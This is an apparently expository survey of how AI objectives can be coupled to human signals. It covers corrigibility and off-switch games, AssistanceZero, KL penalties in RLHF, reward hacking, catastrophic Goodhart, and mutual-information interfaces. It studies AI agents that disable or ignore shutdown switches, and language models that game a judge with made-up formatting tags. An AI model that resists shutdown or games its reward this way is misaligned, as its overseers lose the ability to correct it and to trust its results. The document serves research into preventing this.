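Adding a term that rewards correlation with the human's signals can make the cart follow them again. Following lowers expected reward by 0.05 and yields 0.584 bits of mutual information, so a mutual-information term makes following best at any weight above about 0.086. Partial compliance doesn't help, because mutual information is convex. If the term rewards the match rate instead, the weight must exceed about 0.36, because a cart that always goes left already matches 86% of signals.

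### Whether a confident agent should still follow

If the cart's 95% is justified, the coupling term makes it deliver fewer parcels correctly. One side of the dispute concludes that an agent should defer only while the human has something to tell it. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts this even for a superintelligent system. The contributor's objections are about whether anyone could specify the system's uncertainty well enough. Without those problems, maximising expected utility would be fine, although the system would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would prevent people from shutting it down.

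Critics reply that this leaves people with no protection when the agent's confidence is misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about $U$. If other sources were available, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI built to serve human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

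The cart example gives a rough estimate of how much doubt would justify the added term. If the cart's 95% confidence is sound, following the signal loses 0.05 per round. If the confidence is worthless and the person prefers each corridor half of the time, following the signal gains 0.4. A designer who thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the confidence is worthless should therefore want the cart to follow the signal. But if the cart itself assigned a one-in-nine chance to its evidence being worthless, it would be only 90% sure of left, and with any more doubt it would follow the signal without the added term. The case for a separate term depends on whether there are errors that the designer can suspect but can't write into the agent's beliefs.

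One such error is the assumption that $\theta$ never changes, which is part of the definition of an assistance game. A cart that treats the person's preference as permanent, and starts from even odds, assigns left a probability of 90% after one left signal and nearly 99% after two. After ten left signals, it would keep going left through nine right signals in a row. Even if the person had changed their mind, the cart would treat all nine as noise.

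In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines a more basic error, in the reward function. In Carey's game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at $2+52\theta$. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and however much it learns about $\theta$. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, and no human strategy makes the average result positive. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot calculates that obeying would forfeit a large gain. The off-switch theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

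Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the human can give the order. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including those that work correctly. Giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, and fails if avoiding it slightly raises its reward. Under an earlier proposal for checking the robot's model, the robot obeys for a trial period and acts on its own afterwards only if it has predicted the human's choices well. But a robot whose software treats two different actions as the same one can pass this test perfectly and then always perform the worse of the two. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers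 can verify, so that it still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

Carey's sign-error example also shows that the choice of coupling term matters. At even odds, a cart with a flipped reward does best by reversing the signal. Adding a mutual information term doesn't change this at any weight, because following and reversing the signal give exactly the same mutual information. Adding a match-rate term instead makes the cart follow the signal at any weight above 0.8. Critics of assistance games are asking for obedience to correction, but mutual information rewards any dependable response, including reversal.

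### Corrigibility as a goal in itself

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named this property. A corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. In Carey's summary of the paper's criteria, such a system has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself, and an incentive to build other agents only if they obey too. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their criteria and left the problem open. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds a condition by describing corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

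*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving up any reward, and it considers only the present choice. Preventing a change therefore adds nothing to the score. Hudson proves that the resulting goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can, and reports corrigible behaviour in small grid environments and in language models given the goal in their prompts. These tests are far simpler than the situations that worry Carey, but the method directly addresses the incentive to avoid the button and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

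Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further and argues that corrigibility should be an agent's only ultimate goal. Potham and Harms apply the idea to the large models behind current AI systems in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025). The model's sole objective would be to empower a designated person, the principal, to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would carry out ordinary tasks because obeying instructions is part of that control. In one example, the principal asks for pictures of cats. The agent draws them because ignoring even one instruction would reduce the principal's power to correct it, though the pictures themselves don't affect that power.

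In the notation of the coupled objective, this proposal keeps $C$ and drops $J_0$. The cart example shows one reason to drop $J_0$. With a mutual-information weight of 0.1, following the person earns a bonus of 0.058 per round, which is more than the 0.05 in expected reward that a cart 95% sure of left loses by following. If a correct delivery were worth 10 instead of 1, the loss would be 0.5 and the cart would ignore the person again. Any fixed weight is too small once the stakes are high enough, and high-stakes decisions are where people would most want an agent to accept correction.

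Dropping $J_0$ makes the principal's judgement crucial. In another of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal orders the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry. An agent that donates the unexpired cans to a food bank fails their test, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An agent that refuses to write Holocaust denial fails the test for the same reason. Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, audits and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. The technical limits are a sensible precaution, but by proposing them Potham and Harms concede that the design can't rely on obedience alone.

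Potham and Harms hope that a roughly corrigible model would help its principal make it more corrigible, so that small errors shrink over time. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed. One training method in the plan would reward models on a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the paper cites an earlier attempt that Harms has since discarded. The formula in that attempt subtracted a baseline meant to represent a powerless person, but the baseline turned out to describe the normal case, in which people's actions express their actual values. An agent could score well by making that case as bad as possible. The argument that a confident agent with a wrong model is dangerous therefore seems stronger than any existing specification of what to train instead.

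### Solving an assistance game at scale

Critics have also doubted that anyone could compute good policies for assistance games outside toy problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a test in the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

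PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built houses easily when it had the plan, but was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training most of its placements were wrong, so it learned to build very little. Laidlaw and colleagues then counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions, which raised its share of the house to 3.5%. Also adding a training term that encouraged correct block placements raised that share to 7%. They warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions may gain by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

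AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. One neural network predicts the hidden plan and the human's next action, and the search uses these predictions to compare the assistant's options. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's block actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the simulated human worked alone.

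Real people also found the assistant useful. Each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with that expert. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert, and needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly noticed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. Its objective had no term for responsiveness, but it responded to corrections because each one was evidence about the plan.

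The results depended on a good model of the human, which empowerment-based objectives try to do without. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Simulated humans trained only to earn reward predicted these people's actions badly and built far too fast, while those trained only to imitate built too slowly. A model that combined the two approaches, planning towards the goal but favouring moves that people tend to make, completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the people's 80%. It also generally produced the best assistants.

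The experiment addresses the doubt about computation better than it addresses Carey's objection. The reward function was correct, the goal stayed fixed throughout each session, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models similarly, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's hidden task. The judge's verdict would then be the designer's reward, and the assistant would have no reason to defer to a user who pointed out that the judge was wrong.

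## Staying close to how humans behave

The most widely used coupling term is a penalty on the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a human policy. For a single choice, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H),$$

where $\beta$ is the coupling weight. The formulas are simplest with natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To find the best policy, define

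$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_H(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_H(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(a)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the human probability of each action by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In problems with many steps, the best policy has the same form, but $r$ becomes the total of future rewards and penalties that an action leads to.

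Suppose a person in the cart's place would follow the signal 95% of the time and mistakenly go the other way 5% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.2. On a "right" signal, the human odds are 19 to 1 in favour of right. Going left earns 0.2 more reward, so the odds shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.2/0.2}$ to about 7 to 1, and the cart goes right with probability 0.875. On a "left" signal, the odds in favour of left grow from 19 to 1 to about 52 to 1, and the cart goes left with probability 0.981.

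| $\beta$ | Right on "right" signals | Left on "left" signals | Designer's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copies people) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.981 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.258 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 0 (plain reward) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Below a $\beta$ of about 0.068, the cart mostly goes left on both signals, because the 0.2 advantage of left then outweighs 19 to 1 odds against it. The change is smooth, as is usual under a KL penalty, so a designer who kept lowering the weight would see the reward keep rising, with no sudden jump as a warning. The penalty limits how much the battery reward can worsen the cart's choices, but it never makes this cart better than the people it resembles, because battery use carries no information about where the parcel should go.

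### Reversing the divergence

The order of the two policies in the penalty matters too. With $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H\,\|\,\pi)$ instead, and with every action having some human probability, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_H(a)}{\mu - r(a)},$$

where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the cart then goes right on 78% of "right" signals and left on 97% of "left" ones, for a true value of 0.88.

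The reversed penalty averages over what people do, so it is largest when the agent rarely does something that people do often. Even at a $\beta$ of 0.01, the cart still follows about 5% of "right" signals, compared with about 4 in 100 million under the original penalty. But the reversed penalty does little to discourage actions that people never take. Suppose a third route, across a flower bed, earns the cart 1.5 and no person ever uses it. The original penalty rules it out whatever the reward, because the divergence would be infinite. Under the reversed penalty, at a $\beta$ of 0.2, the cart crosses the flower bed on 71% of "right" signals.

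### Driving among recorded humans

Much of the interest in human-like policies comes from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Any winning strategy is good enough in chess, but a driving agent also has to share conventions with other drivers. Copies of one agent can settle on conventions that no human driver would expect.

The same problem had arisen in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) traces the remedy to research on that game. Jacob and others (2022) added a KL penalty to search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and recovered human-like play in several games. Bakhtin and others (2023) used a human policy in Diplomacy during both search and learning, and their agents coordinated better with human partners. In the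 formula for $\pi^*$, search estimates each move's value, and $\pi_H$ comes from records of human games.

Cornelisse and colleagues applied the idea to driving, in a simulator built from nine-second recordings of real traffic. Their agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. They note that such an agent may well learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side. They fitted a small network to 200 recordings of expert human driving, 30 minutes in all, and froze it as the human policy. They then trained the agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, using the reversed form of the penalty, which is 0.075 times the divergence from the human policy to the agent's.

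The main test placed each agent in 10,000 unseen scenes in which every other road user replayed its recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. SMART, a method that relies on imitation, was also tested.

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Completed without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
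| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes of human data | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART), 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the agent left the road more than twice as often, so its rate of drives without incident hardly changed. The collisions were also much milder. With human data, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without it. Slower driving probably explains much of the drop in severity. The unpenalised agent finished its drives in 38 steps on average and the penalised one in 64, much closer to the pace of the recorded drivers.

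Replayed traffic favours agents that stay close to human behaviour. The recorded road users were responding to a human driver, and they keep to the same paths whatever the agent does. An agent that stays near that driver's path and speed finds the same gaps in traffic, while an equally careful agent with different timing may find another car in its way. The test therefore partly measures how closely the agent matches the recording. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against the recordings. These agents had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

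In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute agent had at-fault collisions in 2.6% of drives and the unpenalised agent in 4.9%. When simple rule-based cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead replaced the recorded traffic, the rates were 2.8% and 3.8%. The 30-minute agent still had fewer at-fault collisions with traffic that reacts, but its advantage was considerably smaller. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far any of these results would apply to real roads.

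### The penalty in language-model training

The best-known use of the KL penalty is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the procedure. Developers start with a model trained to predict text and fit a reward model to human annotators' judgements. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. Many adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. The starting model stands in for the human policy because it learned largely from human writing. The formula for $\pi^*$ weights each possible answer's probability under the starting model by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$.

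Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all leading language models as trained with this penalty. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with a known answer, but the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

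Ackermann and colleagues tested what the penalty contributes, using small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. For general instructions, they measured how often another model chose the trained model's answer over a reference answer. For school mathematics, they measured the share of correct answers after training with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a language model acting as judge.

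| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
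| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped when the model could fool the source of its reward. Without the penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero when a judge supplied the reward, and models learned to raise the judge's scores by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. When a rule checked the answer, the penalty made the smaller model clearly worse. This is a good reason for developers to drop the penalty for mathematics and keep it for rewards based on a judge's impression.

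The last column shows a competing method that makes no reference to human behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploitable errors in a reward tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change in the model's parameters makes the score collapse. They therefore penalise the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the parameters, which steers training towards flatter regions. This method beat the KL penalty in every row. But they note that a reward can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the method would give no protection. Their largest model also had only 3 billion parameters.

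They also tried replacing the reference model with the current one at regular intervals. In a summarisation task, this raised the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries that a scoring model rated above the reference ones from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets may improve training, but they also make the model behave less like people, because the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as for a single round with weight $\beta/i$. After three rounds, the cart with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would follow fewer than half of the "right" signals.

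### Reward hacking and the choice of distance

Laidlaw and colleagues precisely define reward hacking, the danger that these penalties are meant to prevent. It occurs when the designer's reward correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but an agent optimised for the designer's reward ends up with a lower true reward than that policy. In their traffic simulation, the agent raised average speed by having its cars block the highway on-ramps, which left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

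The cart's base policy could instead be the behaviour of people who follow the signal 95% of the time. If both signals were equally common, the designer's reward would have zero correlation with the true value, as with the coin-tossing policy, so the definition of reward hacking wouldn't apply. If people signalled left six times in ten, the correlation would be about 0.09. Always going left would then be reward hacking, because it would deliver correctly 60% of the time instead of 95%.

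Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an agent gains over the base policy in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\;\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain over the base policy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent and the base policy, which is the average of $d_\pi/d_{\text{base}} - 1$ over what the agent visits. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty on the divergence.

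This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it compares the states the agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the designer's reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, an agent could stay close to the base policy by giving only slightly less insulin at each dose, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on actions alone fail to guarantee a lower bound of this kind. Second, chi-squared divergence responds more sharply than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. As the logarithm of the ratio between the behaviour's frequency under the agent and under the base policy grows, the KL penalty increases linearly and the chi-squared penalty exponentially.

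In the diabetes simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and an agent trained with no penalty got −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. A KL penalty on visited states and actions gave −48.9. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. Most of the improvement came from comparing states, and changing the divergence added little.

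Estimating how often an agent visits each state is harder than comparing its action probabilities with the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's and compute the penalty from its output. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because it has no later states to drift into. They differ once a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, so the usual penalty on action probabilities is likely to protect less well in the systems that act most independently.

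### Rewards with extreme errors

The KL penalty has another weakness when the reward contains rare but enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues write the designer's reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, a policy can have arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy while its true value is no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

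Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward with a KL divergence from human behaviour of only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much reward, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore exploit more extreme errors while staying closer to human behaviour as measured by KL divergence. If the tail shrank exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. Chi-squared divergence does not have this particular weakness, because it is about 100,000 for the first change and 100 million for the second.

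Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that have light tails and are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, although the scores for one set of random texts were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

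This danger could arise with future rewards, but there is little sign of it in existing ones so far. A bounded reward rules it out, and training may not find the policies used in the proof, since they are only one family among many that score well. But the reassuring result for light tails assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of quality, which is probably untrue in practice. The cart's reward is bounded and its true value still falls, so a light tail alone is not enough to prevent such a decline.

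### Situations that no human faced

In practice the agent stays close to a model of people, which is least reliable where it has no data. Training such a model makes the divergence from people to the model small, but Cohen and colleagues show that this does not ensure the agent stays close to people. Suppose people never take some harmful action and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that matches the model, and so takes the action 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

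Their main theorem concerns an ideal learner, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any such hypothesis and any event that has never happened before, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and predicts reward maximisation afterwards. Past data fit both equally well, so if the longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, the learner must keep giving it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore diverges from the learner by at most about $\Delta$ bits over its whole lifetime. This bound is small when the event and the reward are both simple to describe.

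Suppose a fire alarm sounds at the cart's fork for the first time, and the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that people always go left during an alarm. If the cart goes left from then on, its total divergence is at most 6.9 nats, because each left turn raises the probability the model assigns to that hypothesis, and so to the next left turn. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the penalty is at most 1.4, and the extra battery reward makes up for it within about 15 rounds. If the cart's reference were the true 95% policy, each left turn would add about 0.3 in penalty and only about 0.1 in reward, so the reward would never make up for the penalty.

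More data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point to developers of self-driving cars, who keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Total variation distance, an alternative measure that compares the probabilities of events directly, does worse even with a perfect copy of human behaviour, because a limit of 1% lets the agent do anything at all one time in a hundred.

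The proof assumes a learner far more capable than existing systems, and Cohen and colleagues accept that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They fine-tuned a language model using Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference seldom gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the tuned model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the part of the argument about exploiting a model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple enough for the theorem to matter in practice.

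One proposed remedy is to replace the human model with an imitator that asks a person for help when its hypotheses disagree. Such an imitator would not assign probability to an action merely because it can't rule out that a human would take it. In theory, staying close to this imitator avoids the problem. The known version takes too much computation to run, so nobody has yet tested it as a reference policy.

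### Copied faults and penalised improvements

Even a perfect model of people includes their mistakes, and how far an agent copies those mistakes depends on the reward. If the cart earned 1 for a correct delivery and nothing otherwise, then with a $\beta$ of 0.2 it would follow the signal 99.96% of the time, although people fail to do so one time in 20. The driving agents show the same effect. The 30-minute human policy completed only 37% of the replayed drives without incident when it drove by itself, while the agent that trained with it as a reference completed 97%.

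An accurate reward corrects human faults at a moderate weight, but the designer has to choose the weight without knowing how accurate the reward is. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the cart is almost perfect with the accurate reward but has a true value of only 0.63 with the battery reward. At a $\beta$ of 5, the cart is safe with the battery reward, but with the accurate reward it improves on people by less than a percentage point.

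The penalty also treats all unusual actions alike, whether people avoid them because they are harmful or have never thought of them. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, an action that people take one time in a million needs a reward advantage of about 2.8 before the agent will take it half the time. That is nearly three times the reward for a correct delivery. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a fixed set of short movement sequences distilled from human demonstrations. The agent can choose only from this set, however much better another movement would work. On tasks for a simulated robot hand, such as opening a door or hammering a nail, this raised success rates, and human judges struggled to tell the agent from a person.

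## Making outcomes depend on the human's commands

A KL penalty needs a record of how people behave in the task. When a person wants to control a prosthetic arm through muscle signals, there may be no such record, and the designer may not know which movements the person wants. Reddy and colleagues built their interface for this situation and trained it only to maximise the mutual information between the person's commands and what happens next.

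### How the objective is built

Let $s$ be the state the person sees, $x$ the command they give and $s'$ the state that follows. Information passes from the state to the command, because people react to what they see, and from the command to the next state, because the interface acts on it. Write $H(x)$ for the entropy of the commands and $H(x\mid s)$ for the entropy that remains for someone who knows the state. The objective adds the two flows:

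$$\underbrace{H(x)-H(x\mid s)}_{I(s;\,x)} \;+\; \underbrace{H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid s,s')}_{I(x;\,s'\mid s)} \;=\; H(x)-H(x\mid s,s') \;=\; I\big(x;(s,s')\big).$$

The second flow measures how far the person can influence the next state by varying the command. Reddy and colleagues use a scrambled keyboard to show why this isn't enough. If someone rearranges the letters at random, each key still types exactly one letter, so the user has as much influence as before, but the keyboard is much harder to use. The first flow is meant to penalise this. Confused users give noisier commands in any given state, which raises $H(x\mid s)$ and lowers the score. If the objective only penalised noise, an interface could score well by frustrating the user into always giving the same command. The term $H(x)$ discourages this by rewarding variety in the commands.

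However, part of this reasoning fails because $H(x\mid s)$ has a minus sign in the first flow and a plus sign in the second, so it cancels. Suppose a screen shows one of two letters at random, and a user copies it on a keyboard with two keys.

| Keyboard and user | State to command | Command to next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout, right key every time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
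| Scrambled layout, keys at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any layout, same key every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The confused typist ignores the screen, but each keypress still determines what appears on the page, so the total is the same as for the perfect typist. The exact objective penalises noise only when different commands lead to the same result, so it rules out the frustrated user but not the scrambled keyboard.

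Reddy and colleagues estimate the quantity by training a small neural network to distinguish real combinations of command and state change from ones with a randomly drawn command. They score the interface by how well the network does on data it hasn't seen. To avoid keeping users waiting, they stop after 1,000 training steps instead of continuing until the estimate settles. A network with so little training probably learns regular behaviour more easily than erratic behaviour, which may be part of why the score favours intuitive interfaces. If so, a more accurate estimate could be worse at identifying them.

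### Tests with users

To check whether the score tracks success, Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 recorded time steps from four earlier studies. Users in those studies typed by eye gaze, used their gaze to steer a simulated robot arm towards a switch or a bottle, or played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. In four of the five domains, the score predicted how well users did, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. That correlation is moderate, and the score could easily be wrong about an interface for a single user. But averaged over users, the interface with the highest score also had the highest task reward in every domain. Some domains had only two interfaces to compare, which makes this test less demanding.

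Reddy and colleagues also trained interfaces on the score, because a score that ranks existing interfaces may still be a poor training target. Twelve people moved a cursor to targets while the interface rotated their mouse commands by an unknown angle. Each participant used five random angles and, in a separate phase, an interface that learned. After every ten attempts, the learning interface computed its score, and an optimisation algorithm chose the next angle. In under 30 minutes, the learning interface let people reach targets much more directly than the random angles did. The rank correlation between the score and performance was 0.87.

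For some participants the interface settled near zero rotation, and for others near 180 degrees, which inverts the mouse. This inversion is like the reversing cart, except that the person can compensate by pointing the other way. Participants reported that angles near 0 and 180 degrees were easy to control and those near 90 and 270 degrees were hard. Exact mutual information should be nearly the same at all these angles, because the cursor's movement reveals the mouse command under any fixed rotation, except where the cursor is stuck at the edge of the screen. The interface therefore probably settled on the easy angles because of how people behaved at the edges and how the network estimated the score.

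The participants' ratings were less favourable than their performance. On a seven-point scale, they rated "the system improved over time" at 5.83 for the learning interface and 3.33 for the random ones. Their ratings for "I felt in control" were 4.92 and 4.08, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the last experiment, the first author played Lunar Lander using hand gestures captured by a webcam. The interface received the distances from the thumb to the other four fingertips and used eight adjustable numbers to convert them into thrust. After 200 games, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface never learned a gesture for the left thruster alone, but the player could descend without tilting by alternating between two gestures. This shows that the method can find a usable mapping that nobody would have designed, but the experiment involved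 only one expert user and a very small interface.

### Choosing the time span

One set of Lunar Lander recordings at first gave a strong negative correlation between the score and task success. In that study, an assistant had prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands. The commands therefore said little about the next state, and the score fell as the landings improved. Reddy and colleagues then replaced the next state with the state $\Delta$ steps later:

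$$I\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+\Delta})\big).$$

When $\Delta$ was set to 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a game, the correlation became positive. The assistant had reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game, because a player who crashes loses all further influence.

The ranking of assisted and unassisted play can flip depending on whether it is based on the craft's immediate movement or its final position. Suppose the player steers left or right. Without help, the craft always obeys the current command, but it crashes in four games out of five, and you can't tell from the wreck where the player was heading. With the assistant, the craft moves in the commanded direction only three times in four but ends up on the intended side nine times in ten.

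| | Information after one step | Information at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 bit | 0.2 bits |
| Assistant | 0.19 bits | 0.53 bits |

Choosing the time span therefore means assuming what the person wants to control, which the commands alone do not reveal. Someone steering a cursor cares about where it moves next, while someone landing a spacecraft cares about how the landing ends. Reddy and colleagues call this the main limit on their method's generality. They also noticed the negative correlation only because the recordings included the true task rewards, which the method is meant to work without. Without those rewards, a designer could have discarded the assistant that saved the craft.

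### Information between successive states of the world

A proposal by Daniel Salami on an online forum, *Using Information Theory to tackle AI Alignment*, leaves commands out entirely. It starts from the premise that people's values are desired changes in the world rather than fixed end states. Given the current state $S_t$, those values define an ideal next state, which random events and human mistakes then distort into the actual next state $S_{t+1}$. Information can only be lost along such a chain, so

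$$I(S_t;S_{t+1}) \;\leq\; I(\text{ideal next state};S_{t+1}).$$

Nobody can observe the ideal state, but the left-hand side involves only observable states. Salami concludes that an agent should maximise the left-hand side, because raising this lower bound should bring the actual next state closer to the ideal one.

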